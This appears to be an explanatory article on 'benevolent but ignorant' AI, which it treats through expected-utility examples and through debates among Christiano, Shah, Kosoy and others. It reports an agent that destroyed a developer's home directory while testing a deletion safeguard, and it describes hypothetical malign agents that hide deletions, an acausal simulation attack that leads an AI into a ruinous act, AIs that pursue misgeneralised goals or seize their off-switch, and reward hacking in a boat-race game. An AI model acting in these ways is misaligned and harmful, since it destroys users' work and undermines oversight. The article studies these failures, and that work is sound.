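# Benevolent but Ignorant AI: Systems That Serve Their User Without Knowing Enough to Do It Safely

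## What a benevolent but ignorant AI is

A benevolent but ignorant AI is a system that aims at what its user wants but lacks knowledge it needs to pursue that aim safely. The user is the person whose wishes the system should serve. For example, an assistant trying to help might delete a folder of finished work because it mistook the folder for rubbish. "Benevolent but ignorant" is a plain description, not an established technical term. "Benevolent" means only that the system's choices follow the user's good as the system estimates it, and implies nothing about feelings.

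In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces modern work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, back to that warning. Wiener was worried about the machine's purpose, and a machine with the right purpose but the wrong facts is a separate problem.

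### Utility, probability and maximisers

A few terms from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, make the description exact. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and a higher number means a more preferred outcome. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely something is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

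EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o that might follow act A. A maximiser is an agent that picks the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it means a dry but encumbered walk whatever the weather, with a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but should now leave the umbrella, because the expected utility of leaving it is 4.4 and that of taking it is 4. So a maximiser that serves somebody else needs to know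 how much better or worse each outcome is for that person, not only how the person ranks them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way to derive such numbers from a person's preferences among gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If a sure trip to Bangkok seems to them exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. Calling an AI a maximiser in this sense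 describes the pattern of its choices, which can hold even if the AI stores no table of utilities.

None of this makes the agent selfish or kind. Yudkowsky and alexei point out in *Expected utility agent* that its scores can reflect any values, including selfishness, altruism, or a preference for paperclips.

Ignorance affects an agent's choices through its probabilities. Decision theorists often read a probability as the agent's own degree of belief, but it can also mean an objective chance or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The difference may hardly matter for a well-informed agent, but it matters a great deal for an ignorant one, because the agent acts on its own degrees of belief even when they are far from the actual chances of what will happen to the user.

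### The disk-space example

A user asks an AI agent, a program that can take actions on a computer by itself, to free some disk space. The agent finds a large folder that nobody seems to have opened for a while. It can delete the folder or leave it alone. If the folder is junk, deleting it is worth +10 to the user. If it holds the only copy of work the user needs, deleting it is worth −60. Leaving it alone is worth 0 either way. Among folders that look like this one, one in ten holds needed work, so the true chance of the bad case is 10%. Deleting therefore has an expected value of

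0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 9 − 6 = +3

and a maximiser with accurate probabilities deletes the folder.

The utilities are invented, but the gamble method gives them a definite meaning. This user would be indifferent between leaving the folder alone and taking a gamble with a 6/7 chance of the freed space and a 1/7 chance of the lost work. Deletion is therefore the better act only when the chance of losing work is below 1/7, or about 14%. The true chance is 10%, close enough to that threshold that a fairly modest error about the folder could lead the agent to make the wrong choice.

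The figure of +3 is an average: nine times in ten the user gains 10, and the tenth time the user loses 60. An agent that has perfectly accurate probabilities and chooses exactly as the theory requires still destroys needed work in one case out of ten. Expected utility can account for a user who finds those odds intolerable, because for that user the loss is worse than −60. At −90 the two acts tie, and beyond that leaving the folder alone has the higher expected utility.

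### Three conditions

An AI belongs to the class when it meets three conditions:

1. It aims at the user's utility.
2. It optimises for that utility, which means that it compares the available acts and picks the one that scores best by its own estimates.
3. It lacks knowledge that safe pursuit of the aim requires.

An AI can try to maximize someone's utility without knowing what that utility is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical model of a robot that tries to get the best result for a human but starts out unsure what the human would count as best. This aim alone is enough for intent alignment, which means trying to do what the user wants, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

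By definition, a benevolent but ignorant AI optimises, which separates it from a system that is merely feeble. A program that seldom acts can hold a false belief for years without hurting anyone, but an agent that searches every folder on a disk for the biggest gain will act on its false beliefs, and the folders it has wrongly judged to be junk will be among the most attractive targets. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes between harms from misdirected competence and harms from incompetence. Benevolent but ignorant AI fits this distinction awkwardly, because an agent can be very good at carrying out a plan while being badly informed about whether the plan is good.

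Every agent lacks nearly all the knowledge there is, but a gap matters only when filling it would change which act is best for the user. An AI cleaning up a disk, for example, doesn't need to know the user's shoe size. Some gaps that matter can't be filled by anyone at the time. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The AI lacked a relevant fact, but that fact may not have existed when it acted. Großmann argues that alignment, like negligence in law, should be judged by standards set in advance rather than derived from the outcome. Applied to ignorance, this means that a gap in knowledge can explain a harm without anyone being at fault.

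### Facts, wishes and the limits of one's own knowledge

Missing knowledge comes in three sorts, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest kind of ignorance is about facts, as when the agent does not know what is in the folder. If it did, it would delete the nine junk folders and spare the tenth, for an average of +9 per folder instead of +3. The user therefore loses an average of 6 per folder, even though the agent makes the best choice open to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with higher stakes, in which an AI running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns it out by overloading it.

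An agent can have all the facts and still not know what the user wants. Suppose it has read every file and found six drafts of an old report. Nothing in the files shows whether the user considers the drafts clutter or a treasured record. The user's stated utility, meaning what the user has said or written down as the goal and taken at face value, may be only "free some space". The true utility is what the user would want if asked with full information and time to think, and it may include keeping the drafts. The agent can also misjudge how much something matters to the user, as with the umbrella. If it correctly ranks lost work below a full disk but puts the loss at −60 when for this user it is −120, it will calculate an expected value of +3 and delete, although the real expected value is 9 − 12 = −3.

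A benevolent AI may not know what people want, or it may not know what its actions will cause. Großmann treats these as parts of a single epistemic problem, with some justification, since both are failures of knowledge. In practice, though, one can occur without the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could choose a course the human knows to be disastrous, if the human has key information that the robot lacks.

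The last gap is in the agent's knowledge of its own limits. An agent that gives the bad case its true chance of 10% does not know what is in the folder, but its probabilities allow for that. This is known ignorance. An agent that puts the chance at 1% has unrecognised ignorance, because nothing in its probabilities reflects how little it has to go on. It values deletion at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 60 = +9.3, about three times the real figure. With only two acts available, both agents delete. But if they move to a disk where one such folder in five holds needed work, the real value of deleting drops to 8 − 12 = −4. An agent that updates its probabilities to match will stop deleting, while one that still puts the chance at 1% will continue.

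### Four agents and one folder

Now suppose the folder is the unlucky one in ten and holds the only copy of work the user needs. Four agents come across it.

| Agent | What it aims at | What it believes about the folder | What it does | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and benevolent | The user's utility | It holds needed work | Leaves it and looks for space elsewhere | No loss |
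| Ignorant and benevolent | The user's utility | It is probably junk | Deletes it and lists it in its report | −60, in plain view |
| Malign | Something the user does not want | It holds needed work | Deletes it and hides the deletion | −60, perhaps unnoticed for weeks |
| Incoherent | No steady goal | Varies | Deletes it on some runs and leaves it on others | Depends on the run |

The ignorant agent and the malign agent delete the same folder and cause the user the same loss of 60, so someone who looked only at the disk could not tell which agent had done it. Großmann makes the general point that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that a system was misaligned. The two agents differ in what they knew. The ignorant agent would have spared the folder if the user had told it beforehand what was inside, whereas the malign agent already knew and deleted the folder anyway. A malign AI,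 in this usage, knowingly acts against what its user or developer wants.

The incoherent agent also differs from the ignorant one because its errors vary from run to run and serve no steady goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. An ignorant agent with a fixed false belief repeats the same error. It may delete the same folder in all twenty of twenty runs, which can look much like determination to an observer.

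Real systems seldom have just one of these gaps, and a case from August 2026 that resembles the example shows how they can combine. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of AI agents leaving temporary files all over his disk, so he asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a cleanup script. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Fable began a safety review of the script unprompted, and Anthropic's safety system flagged the work as risky and switched the job to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, draws on Guillemot's own description to report that the older model found a real hazard: a link inside the temporary folder could lead the script to files elsewhere on the computer. The remedy was a "safe" deletion tool meant to touch only temporary files. To check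 that the tool blocked all other deletions, the AI told it to delete Guillemot's home directory. The tool deleted about 700 gigabytes and left the temporary files in place.

Ignorance fits the events well, though a news report can't establish what a model was aiming at, and this one relies on the user's account. The agent was trying to protect the files it destroyed, but it treated an untested safeguard as if it already worked. If it had seriously considered that the safeguard might fail, it could have tested it just as well on a folder of dummy files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a simpler factual error, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

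### Two opposed claims

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much attention such failures deserve. Some consider them the lesser problem because they expect ordinary engineering and better-informed systems to fix most of them. They would focus the limited effort available on AI that knowingly works against people. Shah and colleagues take this position for the most severe harms. Others argue that safety analysis must treat ignorance alongside hostility, because a well-meaning but badly informed system can still do serious damage.

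The disagreement matters in practice because work on one problem does not automatically help with the other. Jha and colleagues give the example of reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. People worried about incompetent systems have reason to welcome that work, but those who mainly fear an AI takeover may object to it unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it would also make a hostile system more capable.

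## Trying to help and succeeding at it

People who call ignorance the lesser problem usually rely on a distinction between what a system is trying to do and how well it does it. The best-known version is in Paul Christiano's essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which defines an AI as aligned with its operator, or user, when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano later settled on the term "intent alignment" for this property, because other researchers were already using "alignment" for the whole problem of making advanced AI turn out well.

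### The assistant who buys the wrong fruit

Christiano compares the AI with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what the boss wants. Such an assistant can still misread an instruction, miss a bad side effect because they don't know some fact about the world, or foresee the side effect but not realise that the boss would mind. An AI assistant might even make the much worse mistake of building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. None of these errors makes the assistant unaligned under Christiano's definition, which covers only motives. Telling the disk-cleaning agent what is in the folder would make it a better assistant, but no more aligned.

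Suppose an AI buys apples for its user because it believes the user likes them, when the user actually prefers oranges. Whether the AI is trying to do what the user wants depends on how we read "what the user wants". On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the phrase refers to oranges, and the AI is not trying to get them. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the AI is trying to do whatever the user wants, but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so the apple-buying AI counts as aligned.

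An AI with this aim also has a reason to ask. Christiano expects it to weigh how much the choice matters, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong, for instance by not realising that its user would welcome the interruption. It can take its ignorance into account only if it knows about it. If it is wrongly sure that its user wants apples, it has no reason to ask.

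Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. We can't infer what an AI is trying to do from its training objective alone. Evolution, for example, shaped humans for reproductive fitness, but few humans try to maximise it. "What the user wants" is even harder to define. The definition may have no clear meaning for very weak systems.

The definition is also very permissive. In a separate discussion, Christiano accepted that an AI trying to do what people want could in principle kill everyone, even in secret, if it made a bad enough mistake. Christiano thought any sensible definition would have to allow this. An AI that hides a plan to kill people because it knows they would object does not meet the definition, since it is knowingly acting against what they want.

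### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's work on technical AGI safety, used the definition to divide up research. The older approach was to define good behaviour and then build a system that optimises for it. In a comment on the essay, Shah proposed solving motivation first, by building an AI that tries to help, and then competence, by making it good enough to succeed.

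Shah's main reason for separating trying to help from succeeding at it was that the urgent difficulty lies in getting an AI to try. An AI that tries to do what people want will still make mistakes, but these seem much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Shah allowed for exceptions, such as a well-meaning AI that builds an unaligned successor.

The claim rests partly on how each approach fails. If researchers get a definition of good behaviour slightly wrong, a strong optimiser will exploit the error. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people optimise for it. Shah argued that incompetence probably leads to small problems instead. Slightly faulty motivation might not matter much either, because an AI that mostly wants to help may also accept help in correcting its faults.

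Another reason to separate trying to help from succeeding at it is that people can picture a human who sincerely tries to help them, but not one who knows the best possible action for every goal. The separation also leaves room for an AI that learns about its user as it works, an idea that assistance games had already formalized mathematically for a simplified setting.

The weakest part of this argument is the inference that an incompetent system will cause only small problems. This is convincing for a system that is weak at everything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. Such a system's mistakes could be as large as its best abilities allow.

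Shah's partial answer was that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should avoid drastic, irreversible acts until it understood its user better. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that an AI needs some idea of what matters to people before it can tell which acts are drastic. If it is uncertain enough about their values, nearly any act might be drastic. Shah replied that the AI need only predict which acts a human would find crazy enough to want to approve first, much as an employee knows what to clear with a manager. That seems workable in most cases, but it does little to protect the folder, because an agent convinced that the folder is junk will expect no objection to deleting it.

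The split between failures of motivation and failures of competence is not always clean. Dai imagined a faithful imitation of a well-meaning human that can put questions to a superintelligent oracle. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the oracle optimising for something destructive, and the world ends. Shah called this a failure of competence for the imitation alone, but thought the imitation and oracle together have no single motivation for the split to apply to. Christiano was willing to call the combined system unaligned in any situation where the human would ask such a question.

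Dai also worried that the split makes whatever falls under "competence" look unimportant, including the danger that well-meaning AI corrupts its users' values. Christiano partly agreed. He regretted writing that the problems outside the definition were much less urgent, because a definition shouldn't be used to set priorities covertly.

### Honest mistakes with a plan behind them

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed the essay and rejected the claim that motivation is the urgent part. Kosoy argued that intent alignment is too ill-defined and that, where it does have a definite meaning, it is too weak a condition to address the core of the problem.

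A well-intentioned AI can make a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user. If the plan rests on a false premise, every step the AI carries out competently takes the user further towards the same bad result. People tend to picture AI mistakes as slips, such as a wrong file or a clumsy sentence, which err in different directions and partly cancel out.

Kosoy gives the acausal attack as an example of how this could happen systematically. The attack is "acausal" because the attacker never sends anything to its victim, which is instead harmed by its own reasoning about what the attacker might be doing. In the description that follows, Alpha is the helpful AI and Beta is a distant superintelligence with its own aims.

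1. Alpha wants to help its user, so it needs to work out what kind of world lies behind its experiences. Among the possibilities it considers is that it is running inside a simulation.
2. Beta runs a great many simulations of Alpha. Each one has to reproduce everything the real Alpha has seen, including the user's replies, since any mismatch would let Alpha rule the simulation out.
3. Alpha can't tell itself apart from the copies. If it reasons that it is probably one of the many and not the single original, it concludes that it is in a simulation.
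4. Beta designs the simulated world to differ from the real one at a later point, so that some irreversible act is good for the simulated user and ruinous for the real one.
5. Alpha takes the act in order to help. The real Alpha, having reasoned in the same way, takes it in the real world.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes the middle of this sequence as a remote takeover. Beta makes a simulation the most likely explanation of what the AI perceives, and can then change what is most likely true of the AI's surroundings. The entry applies this danger to an AI that tries to identify its programmers and do what they really want. The design that makes such an AI benevolent *de dicto* also makes it vulnerable to Beta, because an AI that cares about whoever is really behind the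 messages can be wrong about who that is.

Whether the attack works depends on how Alpha weighs hypotheses, even if its motive and evidence stay the same. Suppose Alpha thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that Beta exists and runs a trillion simulated copies of Alpha. If Alpha weighs each possibility by the number of copies it contains, it expects about a million simulated Alphas for every real one, and so puts its chance of being the real one at about one in a million. If the act is worth +10 to a simulated user and −1,000,000 to the real one, its expected utility is about 10 − 1 = +9, and Alpha goes ahead. If Alpha instead assigns Beta's existence a one-in-a-million probability first, then divides that probability among the copies, its chance of being in a simulation stays at one in a million. The act then has an expected utility of nearly −1,000,000, and Alpha doesn't go ahead.

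The attack is also doubtful because Alpha has no obvious way of knowing that Beta exists or what it would simulate. A rival superintelligence might run just as many copies in which the same act is a disaster, and the two sets of simulations would then tend to cancel out. The attack works only if one simulation hypothesis stands out from all the others.

Shah thought such a catastrophe was possible in theory but would be surprising, particularly if developers had trained the AI to be corrigible, which roughly means willing to let people correct it. If Alpha can predict that the user would forbid the act and does it anyway, it is not corrigible and hardly counts as intent-aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha may not predict this, because the user would say yes in the world Alpha believes it is in. The real user might also say yes if manipulated first.

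Shah accepted that the example shows how flawed reasoning about the world could systematically lead to an existential catastrophe, but saw no argument that this was likely. The first very capable AIs might never think about simulations, and perhaps nobody could construct a hypothesis that convincing. An AI pursuing the wrong goal seemed to Shah a more likely problem. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is large and would take a long time to solve, and that people had been thinking about this one for some time without finding an easy answer.

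Shah seems to have the stronger argument about likelihood, since so much has to go right for Beta. But Kosoy's more general point doesn't depend on Beta. Any false belief that is stable, confidently held and relevant to a big decision can lead an AI to do harm while trying to help.

### Wrong about the user, or after something else

Kosoy gave a more down-to-earth example: inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. The method needs assumptions about how behaviour relates to goals. If these are badly wrong, the machine may infer and pursue a goal unrelated to the person's real one. Kosoy asked whether this machine is still trying to do what the user wants, and where the line falls between being wrong about the user's wishes and optimising for something unrelated.

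More abstractly, suppose an agent picks the act with the highest expected R, where R is whatever the user truly wants. By definition, this agent is trying to do what the user wants. But if its starting beliefs imply that R is highest when the disk is empty, it will wipe the whole disk, and this will be an innocent mistake. Other starting beliefs could lead it to any other act in the same way. Kosoy wrote that such an agent "can be anything at all" unless the designer builds some specific assumptions about R into its starting beliefs.

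Shah thought that the line would usually be fairly clear to someone with all the information about a case, and that ambiguous cases didn't invalidate the idea. Shah judged that the inverse-reinforcement-learning machine, as Kosoy described it, was not intent-aligned and even more clearly not corrigible. Shah agreed that the verdict depends on how people interpret the algorithm, but thought a good interpretation could still provide a lot of evidence about whether a system is safe.

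Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines two AIs that go wrong for different reasons. During training, both tell people jokes and buy them flowers, and both seem to be trying to make people happy. The first does care about something it has learned to think of as "happiness". When it becomes powerful, it locks everyone in separate, well-defended cells and pumps them full of opiates, because that scores highly on its version of the concept. The second never cared about happiness. It had a mix of other goals, such as acquiring energy and memory, which happened to balance out into pleasant behaviour. When it gains more power, that balance breaks down, and it uses most of the universe for those other goals.

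Researchers often call both cases "misgeneralisation", meaning that a lesson learned in training fails to carry over properly to new conditions. Soares dislikes the word for either case and thinks it fits the second especially badly. Humans who use contraception were never pursuing the concept of reproductive fitness, so they are not misapplying it. The repairs also differ, since the first AI has to learn the right concept, including in extreme cases, while the second has to be made to care about one concept in the first place.

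Soares warns against treating the first AI as benevolent but ignorant, a well-meaning machine with a crude idea of happiness. An AI powerful enough to transform the world will probably understand that people don't mean opiates when they talk about happiness. GPT-4 could already explain why they don't. But one part of the system can have this understanding while another part pursues the crude idea of happiness, and in that case more knowledge wouldn't change what the AI pursues.

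That suggests testing whether an AI changes its behavior when it learns that its user wants something else. Suppose one AI wants to give its user whatever the user wants and believes that this is apples, while another just wants its user to have apples. Both will buy apples. If they are then told that the user prefers oranges, the first will switch to oranges and the second will keep buying apples. By this test, the opiate AI is not benevolent in the relevant sense, because it would keep handing out opiates after hearing every objection.

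The test can fail for a system like Kosoy's inference machine, which interprets everything the user does, including complaining, through a mistaken picture of the user. Suppose it assumes that people protest for show. It might then treat "I prefer oranges" as further evidence that the user wants apples. From outside, it would look just like the AI that only cares about apples, even though correct assumptions about human speech would be enough to fix it. An error of that kind is still ignorance, but the user can't correct it in the ordinary way, by telling the AI that it is wrong.

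### What a guarantee has to assume

Kosoy would rather prove that an AI will perform well than rely on its motive to help. In learning theory, regret is the gap between how well an agent does and how well the best available strategy would have done. For the disk-cleaning agent, it is the 6 per folder that the user loses because the agent is ignorant. A regret bound is a proof that the gap stays below some limit. Kosoy favours a subjective regret bound, which measures regret by the user's own beliefs about the world. The plan is to specify how the AI learns from its user, state the assumptions about reality as exactly as possible, and prove that regret is small under those assumptions.

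If this approach worked, it would also block the acausal attack. The designer would choose Alpha's starting beliefs so that some acts, such as doing nothing or asking the user a suitably restricted question, always count as safe in the short term. Alpha would then be unable to believe any hypothesis that requires it to act at once without consulting anybody.

Shah replied that the safety comes entirely from the assumptions about the starting beliefs, and that intent alignment would be safe too with equally good assumptions. Kosoy agreed about the role of the assumptions, but thought it an advantage to have them written down, with a proof that they are enough. Whether they are true is a separate question that requires physics, cognitive science and common sense. The bound also guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model accurately, and an AI might be able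 to do great damage before it can model its user. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* is sceptical that proving good conduct indirectly can replace working on the problem directly. On Kosoy's approach, an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly on its objective, so a proof that the AI scores well would also show that it leaves the switch alone.

Shah and Kosoy also disagreed about how far theory can be trusted in a messy world. Shah gave the example of engineers who prove a bridge safe against wind and traffic but don't think of resonance, and the bridge collapses. Kosoy answered that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a proof from sound assumptions about the forces would have covered it even if nobody had thought of it. Kosoy thinks testing alone is too risky for something like a superintelligent AI, where even one failure may be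 unacceptable.

Shah argued for working on motivation anyway because time may be limited. Suppose a fair coin will land 21 times and you have to say whether there were more heads than tails. You can build an easy machine that reports each toss with a 1% chance of error, or attempt a perfect machine that you have only a 50% chance of finishing in time. The easy machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Attempting the perfect one gives the right answer 75% of the time, since half the time you end up guessing. Shah meant this to illustrate the principle, not to model AI research, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. The perfect machine would be the better choice if the easy one had a 25% error rate on each toss, or if you had a 98% chance of finishing the perfect one in time.

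### The Boeing 737 MAX

In July 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a real case of an aligned system killing people. The MAX handled differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On two flights the sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have, and both aircraft crashed. The post argues that MCAS was doing what its designers intended and that only its information about the world was wrong.

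The crashes were Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157. Official investigations support the post's general account but are more critical of Boeing, whose designers the post largely excuses. In its final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed MCAS's reliance on one of the aircraft's two sensors as a contributing factor. That sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS also reactivated after the pilots corrected it, more than twenty times on that flight.

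The post attributes both crashes partly to the pilots' lack of training in how to stop the system. That explanation fits the first crash better than the second, because by March 2019 Boeing and the US aviation regulator had issued instructions for switching off the motor that MCAS used. According to the Ethiopian authorities' preliminary report, the crew did switch it off but then could not move the tail surface by hand.

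MCAS was not an AI, and it is best taken as an analogy. Although Boeing could have built the same function with a neural network, as the post points out, MCAS followed a fixed rule and never compared one act with another, so it doesn't meet the definition of a benevolent but ignorant AI. Christiano also doubts that "trying" means much for systems with so little capability.

One could also call the whole aircraft misaligned, since the sensor was part of it. The post accepts this but holds that MCAS itself was still aligned, and that an aligned component in a faulty system can kill people. Another critic might argue that even MCAS was misaligned, because the designers would have wanted it to ignore bad data. As in the dispute over apples and oranges, this objection judges the system by whether it did what people wanted, but under Christiano's definition, alignment depends only on whether it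 was trying to.

One commenter had a different objection, that if MCAS counts as aligned, so does nearly any machine that can hurt someone, including a car, and it is unsurprising that such aligned systems kill. Another pointed to a terminology in which full alignment requires both intent alignment and capability robustness, which is a system's ability to keep pursuing its aim effectively in unfamiliar conditions. By that definition MCAS was not fully aligned, because it clearly lacked capability robustness.

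The case partly supports Shah's claim and partly counts against it. Shah mainly had human extinction in mind, and two air crashes are far smaller in scale. But the crashes killed 346 people, and they came from a very simple system with one false input. MCAS controlled the tail, had no way of representing doubt about its sensor, and activated repeatedly. A more capable system with the same three features could do more harm without worse motives.

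### How newer definitions sort the same mistake

Researchers still disagree about whether an honest mistake counts as misalignment. Jha and colleagues find three ideals behind the term. "Task reliability" means doing what people want the system to do, so any output short of the most competent one is misaligned to some degree. "Social judiciousness" concerns a system's effects on society in the setting where people use it. "Takeover avoidance" concerns what a powerful system optimises for. Here is how these ideals and Christiano's definition treat the agent that deletes needed work because it mistakes the folder for junk.

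| Definition | What makes a system misaligned | The mistaken folder-deleter |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | It isn't trying to do what the user wants | Aligned |
| Task reliability | Its output falls short of the most competent output | Misaligned |
| Social judiciousness | It creates or worsens an undesirable trend in society | Depends on how widespread such deletions become |
| Takeover avoidance | It optimises for undesirable effects in the world | Probably aligned, since it was optimising for free space and the loss was a side effect |

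The entry for takeover avoidance is the least certain. The agent chose the deletion, but whether it "optimised for" the loss depends on whether we describe the act as the agent saw it (*de dicto*) or as it turned out (*de re*).

According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on the dangers of very powerful AI, and later spread to research on ordinary products. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, described language models as not aligned with their users because they can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. A chatbot that sincerely passes on false information is misaligned by that standard but may be fully aligned by Christiano's. Definitions also differ over whether alignment concerns a system's results or how it goes about its work, and whether the system answers to one person or many. These differences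 matter in practice. A manufacturer could truthfully call MCAS aligned in Christiano's sense, but a passenger who took that to mean "safe" would be badly misled.

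## When the stated goal is not what the user wants

An AI that tries to do what its user wants needs a way to determine what that is. What people say they want can differ from what their actions suggest, and they often change their minds once they know more. Two AIs could therefore both sincerely try to serve the same user and do opposite things with the same folder.

### Six meanings of "what the user wants"

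In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI could align with. Here is what each might mean for the disk-cleaning agent when its user types "free some space".

| The AI follows the user's | So it does | With the disk, it might |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user says | Delete whatever frees the most space, including needed work |
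| Expressed intentions | What the user means | Delete only what the user seems to regard as clutter |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Delete the old drafts, because the user never opens them |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Keep the drafts, because they contain notes the user has forgotten about and would want |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Keep tax records that the user would gladly lose |
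| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the user or society defines this | Keep a colleague's files even if the user wants them gone |

Stated utility corresponds to instructions. Gabriel warns against following instructions literally, using the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, an AI trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect points without finishing the race. An AI that followed intentions would avoid this, but people's intentions can be based on ignorance. A user who has forgotten what is in a folder may sincerely intend the agent to delete it.

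An AI can observe a user's behaviour, but many different utility functions fit the same behaviour. A user who never opens the old drafts may not care about them, or may be keeping them for an occasion that hasn't come up. Behaviour also reveals little about what the user would want in rare situations such as emergencies, and some of it comes from addiction. Gabriel, citing the economist Amartya Sen, adds that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they are entitled to.

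True utility is closest to informed preferences. Nobody can observe these directly, so the AI has to start from what the user says and does, then adjust for what it estimates the user would conclude with better information. Each adjustment may be wrong. Gabriel also notes that a rational and fully informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. Serving the user's interests would address the self-harm, but an AI that keeps tax records against its user's considered wishes is no longer doing what the user wants in any ordinary sense. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, which leaves open who chooses those principles.

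### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Nobody can write down everything they care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem to writing employment and business contracts, which never cover every case. People fill the gaps from shared customs and the law, but an AI that can't do this has only the text to go on. The paper proposes work on AI that could fill the gaps as people do.

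Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when such gaps do harm. Their model has a human, a robot and a world with L attributes that the human values. The assumptions are:

- The human always prefers more of any attribute, other things equal.
- A limit on resources stops all the attributes from rising together.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot's goal mentions only some of the attributes (J of them, with J less than L), and its score rises with each one it mentions.
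- The robot improves its score step by step, as far as the limit allows, and the goal never changes.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the state would not be final, because the robot could still lower that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute and get a better score.

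Suppose an assistant has 9 hours a month to maintain its user's computer, and the user values speed, tidiness and backups equally. The value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so every extra hour helps less than the one before. True utility is the sum of the three square roots. The user asks for a fast, tidy computer but forgets to mention backups, so the stated score is the sum of only the first two.

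| Hours on speed, tidiness, backups | Stated score | True utility | True utility with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 | 1.95 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 3.30 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.77 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | Falls without limit |

The best division for the user is 3 hours each. If the assistant starts there and optimises the stated goal, it moves all the backup time to the other two tasks. The stated score rises from 3.46 to 4.24, while true utility falls from 5.20 to 4.24. If it starts with 7 hours on backups, the user benefits at first because backups had too much time. True utility peaks at 3 hours each, then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a simulated content recommender whose designers valued advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being but included only the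 first two in its goal. Early success is therefore poor evidence that a goal includes everything the user values.

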